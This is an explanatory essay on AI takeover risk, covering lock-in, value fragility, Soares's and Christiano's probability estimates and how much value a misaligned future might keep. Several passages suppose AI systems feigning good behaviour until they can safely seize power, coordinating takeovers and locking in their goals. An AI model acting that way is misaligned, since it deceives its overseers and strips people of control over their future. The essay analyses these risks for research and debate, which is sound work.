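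The disagreement seems to come down to timing. Strikes and mutinies have worked in the past because employers and governments needed the people who took part. A backlash that comes while people still do most of the work could change the course of AI completely, but the same backlash a generation later might achieve nothing. We can't tell from historical precedents which outcome to expect, because people were indispensable in all of them, and Jedlička offers his analogies mainly as a heuristic. He also thinks resistance could do harm as well as protect people. He expects that the mere anticipation of advanced AI could set off serious social conflict, which might do as much damage as the technology.

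### Would AI systems keep one another in check?

If there are many powerful AI systems with different goals, perhaps none of them can take over. The best argument for this is that AI systems that trade with one another benefit from stable laws and property rights. They would gain little by robbing humans, and doing so would weaken the rules that protect them from each other. Each generation of AI also faces replacement by a newer one, so it has some reason to support protecting obsolete systems and people. Humans could then live on their capital and pensions, much as retired people do now, even if their labour was worth nothing.

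That is a good argument against assuming that powerful AI systems would automatically choose violence, but it gives less support to the claim that people would keep their share of the future. In the harsher scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, AI systems don't have to steal anything, because they can pay more for land and energy than people can. If AI systems lawfully acquired nearly everything beyond the Earth, people might all be far richer than today but control almost none of the long-run future. That may be a loss of more than 99 per cent of humanity's potential, unless what the AI systems do with their share also has value.

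Competition could also favour selfish AI systems, though the comparison with domestication in *The Selfish Machine* supports a more hopeful view. People choose which systems to keep and can select for docility and obedience, so even intense market competition needn't produce selfish ones. The exception is feral AI, which reproduces and competes without human supervision, and which the same paper treats as a grave danger.

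How reassuring this is depends on whether people can see the trait they are selecting for. A breeder can tell whether a dog bites, but the developers in Christiano's logistics example can't tell whether their system is honest or merely waiting for a safe opportunity, and selecting for good reviews favours both. Christiano also described a more speculative path, in which AI systems with many different goals behave well only so that developers will build more systems like them. If one such system tried to seize power, others might take the opportunity to do the same, even without a common plan. Their rivalry would then determine how they divided the world, but it might not help humans.

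### How a loss could last for millions of years

Every human regime so far has ended, so it's reasonable to ask why an AI regime would be different. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman address the general question in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They use "lock-in" to mean that some important feature of the long-run future is quite uncertain before some point in time and much less uncertain afterwards. Human extinction is one example. Another is a world in which everyone with power holds values from a narrow range and almost certainly always will.

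Past regimes fell for reasons that might not apply to institutions staffed by AI. Foreign armies defeated some, including Nazi Germany, which Hitler said would last a thousand years and which fell after 12. Others changed course when a leader died, or collapsed when their own soldiers turned against them. New technologies such as the printing press spread new values. Software doesn't age, and AI staff who shared the institution's goals would have no reason to mutiny. A regime that already dominated the world would have no foreign enemies, and could probably prevent new technology from helping any internal ones.

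AI systems can also store their goals very accurately. The simplest method is to run each step of a computation on several machines and take the majority answer. If each machine independently makes an error one time in a thousand, the majority of three is wrong only about three times in a million, and the error rate falls exponentially with the number of machines. A disaster such as a meteorite strike could make all the machines in a data centre fail together, so the institution would also keep copies in many places.

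Learning is a harder problem, because an AI system's goals might gradually change as it learns more about the world. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that the institution could regularly reset its systems to an earlier state, or run an unaltered copy of the original AI to judge difficult cases. If it feared change enough, it could also ban philosophy or stop all technological progress. They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could do so while stagnating completely. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that stability for a trillion years is possible too.

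These claims are about what would be feasible, and they assume somebody has solved alignment. The Forethought paper leaves open whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover. A misaligned AI that wanted to build a more capable successor would have its own alignment problem, and if people failed because the problem is extremely hard, the AI might fail too. It would have some advantages, such as the ability to copy itself exactly and, with no rivals left, as much time as it wanted.

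Humanity's loss of control could be permanent even if the AI systems' goals changed. One AI regime could overthrow another every thousand years, and people would still never regain control unless a regime chose to return it or became too weak to keep it. Whether the goals are stable matters more to how much the resulting world would be worth than to whether the loss is permanent.

### One set of beliefs, several numbers

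When an AI harms others by doing what the people controlling it want, that isn't an alignment failure. This excludes a ruler who uses obedient AI to stay in power forever, a terrorist whose AI system helps design a weapon, and an army whose drones hit the targets its generals chose. Such cases still end up in quoted figures, largely because people tend to ask about "the risk from AI" in general. Christiano's 2023 estimates show how many answers that question can have.

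| Outcome | Probability | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15 points from systems that humans build, 7 from later systems that those systems build |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11 points from takeover, 9 from other causes such as war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22 points from takeover, 9 from extinction by other causes, 15 from other permanent damage |

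Powerful AI here means AI that makes human labour obsolete. The rows overlap, so adding them would count some disasters two or three times. A takeover that kills most people within ten years, for example, contributes to all three. The last 15 points cover outcomes such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments, or humanity driving itself crazy while technology changes very fast.

Only the 15 per cent for systems that humans build, about a third of the 46, has much to do with Christiano's own research. The 7 points for later takeovers are a borderline case. In these, the first powerful AI systems don't take over but build smarter ones that do. Christiano told Filan that he regards later risks in general as problems for a future civilisation largely run by AI systems, not really for people today.

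The choice of definition also changes the expected loss. Suppose again that a takeover leaves 5 per cent of the future's value, and that extinction leaves nothing and the other kinds of permanent damage leave half. (These shares are invented.) The expected loss from takeover by human-built systems is then 14 per cent, as before. Including later takeovers raises it to 21 per cent, and including everything in the bottom row raises it to about 37 per cent.

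All of these probabilities are very rough. Christiano said he might give 50 per cent for something one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after, so the difference between 20 and 22 in the table means nothing. The relationship between the categories is more reliable. Irreversible damage includes takeover, so it must be at least as likely.

Some disasters are also hard to attribute. Christiano expects AI to speed up everything, so that changes which once took centuries might take a couple of years. If a nuclear war broke out during that period, people might blame AI, much as one could blame the industrial revolution for the wars that industry made possible. He thinks this would be reasonable, but it would make many other risks count as AI risks. His 2023 estimates, however, don't count deaths as "from AI" if people survive the arrival of powerful AI and something else kills them soon afterwards.

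He also worries, separately from alignment, that humanity might settle on the wrong values. AI will change how people talk and think about what they want, and if they end up with bad values, they will by then be content with them. The economist Robin Hanson goes much further with this kind of comparison. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, he objects that the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares proves too much, because it would apply to any descendants changed by training or natural selection, including biological ones. One possible reply is that AI systems might differ from people far more than grandchildren do, and gain power far faster. Still, the objection shows that if we count any large and lasting change in values as a failure, then failure is close to certain with or without AI.

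Which figure is useful depends on the decision. Someone funding alignment research needs the narrow one, and a government deciding how fast AI should advance needs something closer to the 46. The categories also interact, because a ruler who wants a permanent dictatorship needs AI staff that reliably obey, and alignment research could help provide them. Suppose alignment has a 15 per cent chance of failing, and a dictator takes over permanently in a tenth of the futures where alignment succeeds. The chance of avoiding both is 76.5 per cent. Solving alignment completely would raise that to 90 per cent if the risk of dictatorship stayed the same, but only to 80 per cent if reliable AI doubled that risk.

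## How much would a future run by misaligned AI be worth?

The expected loss depends on both the probability that alignment fails and the share of the future's value that would be retained if it did. People disagree about that share at least as widely as they do about the probability. Some think it is practically zero, some think it could be close to one, and some worry that it is negative.

Nobody can measure how much a future run by misaligned AI would be worth, so estimates come from arguments about what goals the AI systems would have, whether they would be conscious, and what makes a future good.

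### The case that almost nothing would remain

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) makes the best-known argument for a retained share near zero. He claims that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail. He would be happy with a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures and projects he couldn't understand, but he thinks such a galaxy will only come about if something that values it steers the future towards it.

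His examples are minds that have almost all human values and lack just one. A mind that lacks boredom might find a single excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. One that cares about feelings, but not about whether they correspond to anything real, might feel that it had made a great discovery or helped a friend without ever doing either. The opposite kind of mind would make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know whether this last mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.)

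To call value fragile is to treat it as a product of factors rather than a sum. If the value of a future were the product of ten factors, an AI that let one fall to zero would deliver nothing, whereas if it were the sum of ten equally important parts, an AI that cared about nine of them would deliver about 90 per cent. Yudkowsky gives no such formula and says only that some single omissions would be fatal.

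Values missing from an AI's goals matter more when the AI has more power. *Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead to importantly different places under extreme optimization. For example, a person who never gets bored has little effect on how varied the world is, because they control very little of it and live among people who do get bored, but an AI that never gets bored and controls a galaxy could eliminate variety there.

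Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence wouldn't see its goal as stupid, because it would judge the goal by its own standards and find nothing wrong with it. He also expects most powerful optimizers to explore efficiently for a while and then repeat the best thing they have found, because they lack the human taste for novelty for its own sake. Others have suggested that boredom must be universal, because a creature that never tries anything new misses better options. But exploring stops being useful in this way once the best option is found. Someone who only wants the best lunch in town can try every restaurant once and then eat at the best one forever.

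These examples show that a future shaped by values close to human ones can still be worthless. They don't show how likely real AI systems are to have values that differ from ours in one of these ways. Yudkowsky mostly states his conclusion, and says that the full defence of it depends on about three quarters of what he had written on the blog Overcoming Bias. He was also writing long before developers trained AI systems on enormous amounts of human text, and that training might make some of the omissions less likely.

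### Soares's seven outcomes

Soares (2022), in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, gave probabilities for a similar view. Rob Bensinger, who expanded the essay from Soares's draft and their conversations, divided possible futures into seven classes and asked Soares how likely each was under different rulers. Soares answered in odds, which the table converts into percentages. The table includes his answer for a random alien species that has solved its own alignment problem and takes over tomorrow.

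| Outcome | What it means | Humans with aligned superintelligence | Random aliens | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of potential value | Nearly 100% | 1% | Under 0.5% |
| Weak Utopia | Loses more than 5%, but at least as good as filling reachable space with glorious, merely human civilisations | Under 0.5% | 1% | Under 0.5% |
| Pretty Good | At least as good as filling it with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 | Under 0.5% | 43% | Under 0.5% |
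| Conscious Meh | Worse than that but no worse than empty space, with a lot of conscious experience | Under 0.5% | 22% | 10% |
| Unconscious Meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience | Under 0.5% | 27% | 90% |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than empty space | Under 0.5% | 5% | Under 0.5% |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | Under 0.5% | Under 0.5% | Under 0.5% |

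If the Pretty Good threshold is a tenth of humanity's potential, the last column implies a retained share below 2.5 per cent. The tenth is an invented figure and probably a generous one. The three best classes have a combined probability below 1.5 per cent, so they contribute less than 1.5 percentage points. Conscious Meh has a probability of 10 per cent and a value below the threshold, so it adds at most one more point. On Soares's view the retained share is probably far lower, since he thinks a large factor is lost at each step from one kind of ruler to the next.

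There is some reason to doubt the first column. Soares defines success as solving every problem involved in aiming superintelligence at what people would ideally want, which practically guarantees a Strong Utopia. Intent alignment is a weaker condition, because an AI can do what people ask for when they ask for something mediocre. If intent alignment alone would be worth less than Soares's version of success, any given future under misaligned AI would be worth a larger fraction of what success would bring.

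He ranks aliens above AI even though humans build the AI. He argues that evolution shaped both humans and aliens for something like long-run reproduction, and that the resulting mix of drives is fairly likely to include some we would recognise, such as care for offspring. AI developers instead optimize for whatever makes a system capable quickly. He expects the resulting goals to have much less in common with ours, and the futures built on them to be simpler and more uniform.

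He also expects that most misaligned superintelligences would not be conscious. To show that powerful goal-seeking doesn't require consciousness, he imagines a time machine that acts at random and resets the universe unless the result is full of paperclips. In the one history that survives, the machine would seem to overcome every obstacle, although it does no thinking. He is 90 per cent confident that, among hundreds of randomly produced superintelligent AI systems, fewer than 1 in 100 would be conscious.

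The time machine shows that optimization without experience is possible in principle. But engineers can't build it, and the machines they can build have to find their plans through some sort of information processing, which might or might not involve experience. Soares bases his 90 per cent on a partial theory of human consciousness that he doesn't set out in the essay. He calls all his numbers rough and unstable.

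### How a misaligned future could still be good

An AI can also care about human values and something else at once. The essay *On the fragility of values* argues that values are fragile when somebody tries to define them, but fairly robust once they are fully inside an AI's goals. Suppose an AI maximizes $U + W$, where $U$ is everything humans value and $W$ is some other interest that can't be worth less than 0 or more than 1. Let $x^*$ be the world it chooses and $x_U$ the best world by human standards. Since the AI prefers its own choice,

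$$U(x^*) + W(x^*) \ge U(x_U) + W(x_U)$$

and because $W$ can differ by at most 1 between the two worlds,

$$U(x^*) \ge U(x_U) - 1$$

If the best human future is worth 100 on this scale, the AI's future is worth at least 99. This guarantee depends on the limit on $W$. An AI that also wanted as many paperclips as possible, and valued each one as much as the last, might give up all of $U$ to get them. The guarantee also depends on somebody building all of $U$ into the AI, which Yudkowsky thinks people will get wrong.

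In a 2018 essay, which *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* later analysed, Christiano considered whether an unaligned AI could still be morally valuable. An AI that isn't trying to do what people want might still be a successor whose flourishing they should welcome, much as parents can welcome the lives of children who don't obey them.

He doesn't think this happens automatically. People who feel warmly about AI descendants tend to compare them to children, who might spread through the universe making strange art. He thinks it would be just as accurate to compare them to companies, such as an automated PepsiCo that might spread through the universe doing something that resembles maximizing profit. He also doubts that an AI whose wishes aren't good in themselves would produce much value by accident, because he wouldn't expect its wishes to overlap enough with ours.

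Christiano's main example of a good successor comes from a scheme he calls implausible. Researchers simulate the evolution of life on Earth, restarting the simulation until it produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, and then show its members the real world and give them control of it. Because they would run on computers, they could think much faster than we do and would survive most ecological disasters. Christiano would want to check beforehand that they were decent, for example by testing whether they would make the same offer to another civilisation in their position. A commenter objected that making this check reliably might be as hard as aligning an AI. Christiano thought it looked much easier, since anyone who could rerun evolution could also watch how the simulated people behaved in many situations.

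Few people expect anyone to try this, but the retained share could be high if someone did. The case would still count as misaligned because the simulated people wouldn't be trying to do what we want. Under Soares's broader definition, an AI is aligned if it is aimed at what we would ideally want, so the same outcome might count as alignment. People therefore disagree about the retained share partly because they disagree about which good outcomes count as failures.

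Christiano thought the question of which AI systems would be good successors might be the most important in moral philosophy, and that very little work had gone into it. Most philosophical questions can wait until people have aligned AI to help them, but this one affects whether to hand over control at all. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he called unaligned AI "probably not that bad". That doesn't fit well with the near-total loss he described to Filan in 2021, unless he thought a typical failure would be much milder than a maximal one or had become more pessimistic by then.

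### Does it matter whose preferences come true?

Some utilitarians go further than Christiano. Under total utilitarianism, the best future is the one with the greatest total welfare across everyone who ever lives. Welfare depends on pleasant and unpleasant experiences in the hedonistic version, and on how far beings get what they want in the preference version. Neither version gives extra weight to humans. On either version, an AI civilisation with as much welfare as a human one would be just as valuable, even if it didn't share human values.

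The question is then whether misaligned AI would create less welfare. One reason to think it wouldn't is that AI could be conscious. Octopuses and humans are both widely thought to be conscious, but their last common ancestor was a very simple worm that lived over 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in each, it may be common among complex minds. Many leading theories also explain consciousness by how a brain processes information, and an AI could process information in the same way.

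An odd goal wouldn't rule out satisfaction either. Most utilitarians would count the pleasure a person feels on getting a luxury watch they longed for, even though the watch has no cosmic importance. By the same reasoning, they should count the pleasure of an AI that longs for a paperclip and gets one, if it feels any. Developers also train AI systems largely on human writing, so the systems might absorb many human ideas about what matters, even if their preferences don't quite match human ones.

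Humans, meanwhile, don't run the world as utilitarians would. Few people want to create as many happy beings as possible, and the sentient creatures people now breed in the largest numbers are farm animals raised for food. People who controlled aligned AI might spend most of its output on themselves and their families. On this view, the retained share could be around 100 per cent, or higher if the AI systems turned out to be more utilitarian than their makers. This applies only to the long-run total. The people alive during a takeover could still lose everything, and a utilitarian who accepts the argument can support alignment research for their sake.

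The best reply is that most of the welfare could come from a small number of people who set out to create it. A planet-sized computer used specifically to support wonderful lives might contain far more welfare, perhaps over a hundred times more, than the same computer would produce as a side effect of accounting or running factories. If 90 per cent of wealthy people wanted land on Earth or the most beautiful stars, the other 10 per cent might buy most of the remaining galaxies cheaply. The value of a future under human rule would then depend mainly on what thoughtful altruists would do with those galaxies, and much less on how selfish the average person is.

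A commenter on *On the fragility of values* countered that the modern economy produces a great deal of carbon dioxide, although nobody is trying to maximize it. That is true, but an economy that was trying to produce carbon dioxide could make vastly more. *intro to caring about ai alignment as an ea cause* similarly argues that a single AI in control of everything, even if conscious, would be one mind in a universe of mostly dead matter, with almost all of the resources that could have supported good lives used for something irrelevant.

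A toy model helps show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose there are a million possible value systems, and humans hold a thousand of them, including yours. Aligned AI gives each human value system equal weight, so yours gets a thousandth of the future. If a misaligned AI instead holds a random selection from the full million, yours gets a millionth on average, however many the AI holds. By your standards, the misaligned future is then worth 0.1 per cent as much as the aligned one.

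If there is instead a 20 per cent chance that training gives the AI roughly the human selection, and an 80 per cent chance that its selection is random, the average weight on your values rises to a little over a five-thousandth and the retained share becomes about 20 per cent. The result depends almost entirely on how much of human morality gets into misaligned AI systems. Training on human text is a reason to think some does. But an AI that has seized power is a special case, because whatever values it absorbed didn't stop it from taking control from people.

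Hanson's objection about changed descendants partly applies here too, since utilitarianism barely existed as a movement 500 years ago. The usual answer is that our descendants will have bodies and minds like ours and much of our culture, so their values should stay closer to ours than an AI's would. This is plausible for a few generations but much less certain over a few million years.

### A small amount of kindness

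Soares expects misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone. In a public exchange with him, Christiano objected that an AI might care about humans a tiny bit, which could be enough for it to spare them. Keeping humanity alive and comfortable might take a trillionth of the resources of a civilisation that had settled the galaxies around it. Humans often care slightly about weaker creatures, so Christiano sees little reason to be nearly certain that an AI wouldn't. He still estimated about a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill billions of people.

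Soares doubts that human concern works like this. He might spend five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but not if the same money could help the fish grow into something richer by his own standards. An AI with faint concern for people might likewise transform them into whatever it found most appealing. Christiano replies that if normal people wanted to help a creature and found that it hated the proposed help, they would try something else. He thinks kindness usually includes some respect for what the other party wants, and he sees no reason why this should be nearly impossible in an AI.

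This dispute matters enormously for everyone alive, but it hardly changes how much of the future's value a total utilitarian would count as retained. If the AI gives humanity a trillionth of the resources and wastes the rest, the long-run loss is still practically 100 per cent. The choice of moral theory can matter more here than the prediction of what AI will do. For example, different theories would give very different scores to a future in which AI systems leave people in comfort on Earth, take everything else, and fill the galaxies with more AI systems that always get what they want but feel nothing.

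| What a person counts | Retained share in this future |
|---|---|
| Pleasant experiences, whoever has them | Close to zero, since nearly all experience is on one planet |
| Satisfied preferences, whoever has them | Possibly 100% or more |
| The welfare of people alive today | Close to 100% |
| The survival of the human species | Close to 100% |
| What humans would value after long reflection | Low on Soares's view, though he thinks unconscious civilisations might be worth something |
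| The avoidance of suffering | Possibly 100% or more, since the AI systems can't suffer |

### Would other humans do any better?

Carlsmith points out that the theoretical arguments that tiny differences in values would ruin the future are quite general, and that without further assumptions about human beings, they could easily apply to differences between one person's values and another's. Two people who agree about almost everything today might want to do very different things with a billion galaxies. If one wanted as much pleasure as possible and the other a great variety of lives, each might find the other's perfect universe nearly worthless.

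People who defend strong fragility therefore need to explain why humans are different. They often suggest that human values would converge with enough time to reflect and learn. Another suggestion is that personal wants are quickly satisfied. Nobody could use a galaxy's worth of food and houses, so even a fairly selfish person might leave nearly everything to others. Both ideas are plausible, but there is no direct evidence about what people would want after a million years of thought.

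The retained share is a ratio, so it is affected by how well other humans would do. Let $h$ be the value of a future under general human control, as a fraction of what you would achieve if everything followed your own considered values, and let $m$ be the same fraction for misaligned AI. Then

$$r = \frac{m}{h}$$

In one discussion among people who work on alignment, a participant guessed that general human control would keep about two thirds of the value and AI control about a ninth. The retained share is then (1/9)/(2/3), or about 17 per cent, so a 15 per cent chance of failure would mean losing about 12.5 per cent of the expected future. The participant had almost no confidence in the numbers, but they are an example of moderate fragility, where humans do clearly better than AI and neither comes close to zero. If fragility were so strong that $h$ was also tiny, $r$ could be almost anything,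 and aligning AI with humanity in general would secure very little of what any one person valued.

It is harder to compare a future run by misaligned AI with one run by a small group of humans who used obedient AI to seize power permanently. The group might be better than an AI because humans are certainly conscious, and most of them have some capacity for sympathy and for changing their minds. But people who seize absolute power are likely to be unusually ruthless, and some might enjoy domination for its own sake. Developers usually try to make their AI systems considerate, and some of that consideration might survive even in a system that turned against them.

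We can't say whether an AI takeover or a human dictatorship would be worse without knowing more about how the takeover happened. An AI that roughly shared its developers' stated values but was impatient with human mistakes might be preferable to a sadistic dictator, but a dictator who cared about their children and grandchildren would probably be preferable to an AI that wanted molecular paperclips. Soares is fairly optimistic about ordinary humans without superintelligence, as long as nobody else conquers them and dissatisfied groups can always leave to settle somewhere new. If they can't leave, he sees a big chance that humanity gets stuck in a bad state, and life under a permanent dictator fits that description.

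People might also hand control to AI on purpose. An essay from Forethought considers whether the best future is one in which AI systems make most of the important moral decisions, and lists power grabs and lock-in among the risks. A deliberate handover would be very different from a takeover, because people could choose which systems to trust and might be able to transfer control gradually. A takeover selects for AI systems that were willing to act without permission.

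### Futures worse than nothing

The retained share can be negative, because a misaligned AI could create a future worse than an empty universe, which would contain neither joy nor suffering. The usual worry is that the AI would be indifferent to suffering. Pain evolved because it guides behaviour effectively, and an AI that needed vast numbers of workers might find that workers capable of pain did the job best. An indifferent AI would have no reason to choose a kinder design that was even slightly less efficient.

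How much suffering to expect depends on what suffering requires. If quite simple programs can suffer, an indifferent AI might create enormous numbers of them without noticing. If suffering requires something as specific as a particular kind of self-model, the AI might create hardly any programs that suffer. Advanced AI might also not need pain, just as people working hard towards a goal mostly manage without it. Fear and stress seem more likely than pain to be useful to an intelligent worker.

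Giving AI values closer to ours doesn't necessarily make this risk smaller. Soares notes that rulers who share some of our values have more power to affect the things we care about, for better or worse. A universe of molecular paperclips would be a near-total loss, but it would contain no torture. He thinks the worst outcomes, like the best, are most likely to come from conscious beings whose goals involve consciousness. He still guesses that overlap with human values improves the average outcome. Partly aligned AI might save part of the future, but it could also produce an outcome worse than complete failure.

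Suppose a misaligned future has a 90 per cent chance of being worth nothing, an 8 per cent chance of being worth a fifth as much as an aligned one, and a 2 per cent chance of being as bad as the aligned one is good. Its expected value is then 0.016 − 0.02, or −0.4 per cent of the aligned future's value, so the expected loss if alignment fails is 100.4 per cent. If the worst outcome were five times as bad, the loss would be 108.4 per cent.

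Whether misaligned AI is better or worse than nothing can therefore depend on a small probability of a very bad outcome. Soares gives Strong Dystopia less than 0.5 per cent in his table, and thinks it has practically no chance. If it had a 0.4 per cent chance and was five times as bad as a utopia is good, it would lower the expected value by 2 per cent of a utopia's value, which is about the most that the better outcomes could add. People with suffering-focused ethics, who prioritise preventing suffering over creating happiness, would subtract more. Those who see no particular reason for an AI to create extreme suffering expect the expected value to be close to zero or slightly positive.

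### What other civilisations would do with the space

The comparisons above are between misaligned AI and an empty universe. But if humanity died out and left nothing behind, aliens might eventually settle the galaxies that humans would have used. Extinction would then destroy less than the whole value of the future.

Soares thinks such aliens probably exist. If intelligent life is fairly common, the first civilisations to expand will take most of the available space, and new species can only appear while some of it is still free. We should then expect to find ourselves early in the universe's history, as he thinks we do. He guesses the nearest aliens are over 100 million light years away, because otherwise they might have reached Earth already. He also guesses that a random alien civilisation would be much better than empty space but much worse than humans with aligned AI.

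If a nuclear war or an asteroid killed everyone, the share of the lost value that aliens replaced would be roughly the fraction of our space they eventually used, multiplied by how much value they created there compared with what we would have created in the same space. If they used three quarters of the space and created 40 per cent as much value there, they would replace 30 per cent of what humanity lost. If the nearest aliens were 500 million light years away, stars within about that distance of us would burn for hundreds of millions of years before anyone arrived.

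This consolation mostly disappears if an AI that expands into space causes the extinction. Such an AI would take the galaxies first and could probably defend them, so aliens would get only the ones it hadn't reached. If it did nothing worthwhile with its galaxies, the outcome would be worse than extinction by asteroid. Christiano's comparison with a barren Earth therefore depends on whether aliens would otherwise settle the region. A future under AI might be slightly better than a barren Earth in an otherwise empty universe, but much worse if aliens would one day have filled the surrounding space with good lives.

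Aliens also change the percentages, because Greaves defines the total at stake as the difference in value between humanity's future and immediate extinction. Suppose an aligned future is worth 100 units and extinction is worth 30 because of what aliens would create, so 70 units are at stake. An AI that takes everything and creates nothing loses 100 units, or about 143 per cent of the total at stake. If aliens would produce only a hundredth of the value that humans could, which is closer to Soares's view, the same loss is about 101 per cent, and the aliens make little practical difference.

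Distant civilisations could also raise the retained share through what decision theorists call acausal trade, though this is more speculative. Two civilisations that can never meet might still be able to predict each other's choices, and each might do something the other would like because it expects the same in return. The participant who guessed a ninth for AI control left acausal trade out of the calculation, but thought it might account for half the value of a universe under misaligned AI. Another participant feared that a misaligned AI might instead compete with better civilisations or manipulate vulnerable ones elsewhere, and do more harm that way than it could do good at home. Neither guess is well supported, and the first assumes that the AI would have some reason to honour a bargain with beings it will never meet.

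## Can general reasoning support a figure near 10 per cent?

Nobody has a record of civilisations that built advanced AI, so there is no failure rate to look up. In August 2019, Paul Christiano, then on OpenAI's safety team, explained to AI Impacts what he does instead. AI Impacts was interviewing him for a project on why some researchers are optimistic about AI (Bergal, 2019, *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*).

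He called his 10 per cent "kind of a random number", though he thought it was less than 50 per cent. He also admitted that he sometimes anchors on numbers he has given before, so he may repeat a figure for years without reconfirming it.

### Few problems can be this costly

Christiano begins with what he would have expected before hearing any argument for pessimism. People who build an AI will probably try to build one that does what they want, and that might be the end of the matter. Besides, most things can't destroy 10 per cent of the future's expected value, because if a hundred things did, almost nothing would remain. He guessed a thousandth, then something smaller, and said he wasn't good at arithmetic. The correct answer is

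$$0.9^{100} \approx 0.000027$$

or about 0.003 per cent.

The better the future someone expects, the fewer losses of 10 per cent their estimate allows. An estimate that humanity will end up with half of its potential allows six or seven. If people have proposed 500 threats to the long-run future (an invented number), only about 1 in 75 of them can be that serious, so anyone with this estimate should start out doubtful about a new one. An estimate of 1 per cent allows about 44 such losses, which makes each new threat much more likely, at the outset, to be one of them.

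Shah argued in *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* that there can't be too many things that each reduce the future's expected value by 10 per cent, or there would be none left. A commenter called TurnTrout replied that this didn't follow, because it assumes that the future has a lot of expected value, which is part of what pessimists dispute. TurnTrout thought there were good general reasons to believe it, but couldn't find them in the interview. Another reader imagined ten Death Stars attacking the Earth one after another, each destroying 90 per cent of the remaining value. The first would reduce it from 100 to 10, the second to 1, and so on. Some value would always remain, so arithmetic alone can't rule out such a future.

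Shah later added a note to his sentence pointing readers to a better form of the argument in the comments. Suppose half of all possible worlds are fragile, with a hundred problems that each remove 10 per cent of the world's remaining value, and the other half are robust, with none of these problems. A robust world is then worth nearly 38,000 times as much as a fragile one, so practically all of the expected value is in the robust worlds. If misaligned AI is one of the hundred problems, it removes 10 per cent of the value in half of all worlds. But solving it would raise expected value by only about 0.0003 per cent, because the worlds it helped would still be nearly worthless.

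This version requires only a reasonable chance that the future is good, because the good worlds then account for most of the average. To reject the conclusion, a pessimist has to be extremely confident that we live in a fragile world.

Rafael Harth, another commenter, objected that the argument concerns where value comes from and has no bearing on probability. Half of the worlds in the example are still doomed. Someone else compared it to falling from a 90-storey building. Most of the expected value is in the cases where there is a net, but the person falling will almost certainly hit the ground. Richard Ngo accepted Christiano's argument but still thought the summaries were misleading. He described the argument as part of a decision procedure in which Christiano sets aside the worlds where little value is left to save.

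Christiano's 10 per cent is an expected loss, so he can legitimately weight worlds by their value. But this makes the figure much less reassuring than it seems, because someone who thought most worlds were hopeless for other reasons could sincerely give the same figure.

Even for decisions, the robust worlds may be the wrong ones to focus on. The commenter Ofer pointed out that if a robust world turns out well whatever anybody does, there is no reason to plan for it. The worlds that matter most might contain a single serious threat, where civilisation loses 10 per cent of its expected future if it takes the threat seriously and 90 per cent if it doesn't. If a tenth of possible worlds are like this, taking the threat seriously gains 8 per cent of a good future on average, thousands of times more than solving one problem in the fragile worlds.

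A reader of Shah's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out a related problem. Suppose AI, pandemics and nuclear war would each be certain to destroy everything if neglected. Fixing one or two of them would save nothing, but fixing all three would save the whole future. A forecaster who asks how much of the future each threat removes while the other two remain will answer "none" three times. A low figure for AI can therefore mean either that AI is fairly safe or that something else is likely to ruin the future anyway.

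The prior is a decent reason to start with a low estimate, but it doesn't determine whether that estimate should be 10 per cent or 1 per cent. Christiano bases his estimate mostly on how much the specific arguments about AI should change his view.

### Several chances to escape

He sees two main arguments for pessimism. People might be unable to tell an honest AI system from one that is waiting for its chance, as in his logistics example. Or they might have no test for whether an action was right, in which case training can't select for right actions. He is less impressed by the argument that good goals are a tiny part of the space of possible goals, because the programs that can do your taxes are also a tiny part of the space of possible programs, and people find them anyway. Overall, he puts the odds that there is a real problem at about two to one.

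Even if there is, he counts several "saving throws", a term from role-playing games for a dice roll that lets a character escape harm. People might cope with the problem just by trying. Researchers might solve it on paper in advance, which he gave at least a one in three chance. If nobody solves it, people might decline to build AI systems that would destroy everything they value. Unaligned AI might also turn out not to be so bad, though he said this last possibility doesn't contribute much to his estimate.

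Christiano didn't multiply these chances together in the interview, but we can do so by inventing numbers for the ones he didn't give. Each probability below assumes that everything in the rows above it has already gone wrong.

| What has to go wrong | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| There is a real problem | 2/3 | Christiano's two to one |
| Ordinary effort doesn't fix it | 1/2 | Invented |
| Nobody solves it on paper in advance | 2/3 | Christiano's one in three |
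| People build the systems anyway | 3/5 | Invented |
| Share of value lost if they do | 9/10 | Invented |

The product is 12 per cent. No row is below 50 per cent, and someone who held all five views could still consider themselves quite worried. Multiplying moderate probabilities gives a small result, and one that is very sensitive to the value in each row. Setting each of the first four rows to 80 per cent gives an expected loss of 37 per cent, and setting all five to 95 per cent gives 77 per cent.

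Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would put higher numbers in nearly every row. Christiano understood them to put the chance of a solution on paper close to zero. His own optimism comes partly from experience with algorithms. If you write down random algorithmic problems, he says, many are impossible, and most of the rest can be solved with one, ten or a hundred years of work. Solvable problems that take enormous effort are rare. Factoring large numbers is one of his few examples of a clean problem that people have worked on for a very long time. A few failed attempts are therefore weak evidence that a problem is really hard.

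Shah agrees about clean problems but doesn't think alignment is one, because nobody has stated it formally without intuitive concepts such as "trying to do something". The objection is good, and Christiano partly concedes it, since he thinks messy problems are less likely to be impossible but more likely to need a lot of work. That would make a solution on paper less likely and leave more of the work to ordinary effort.

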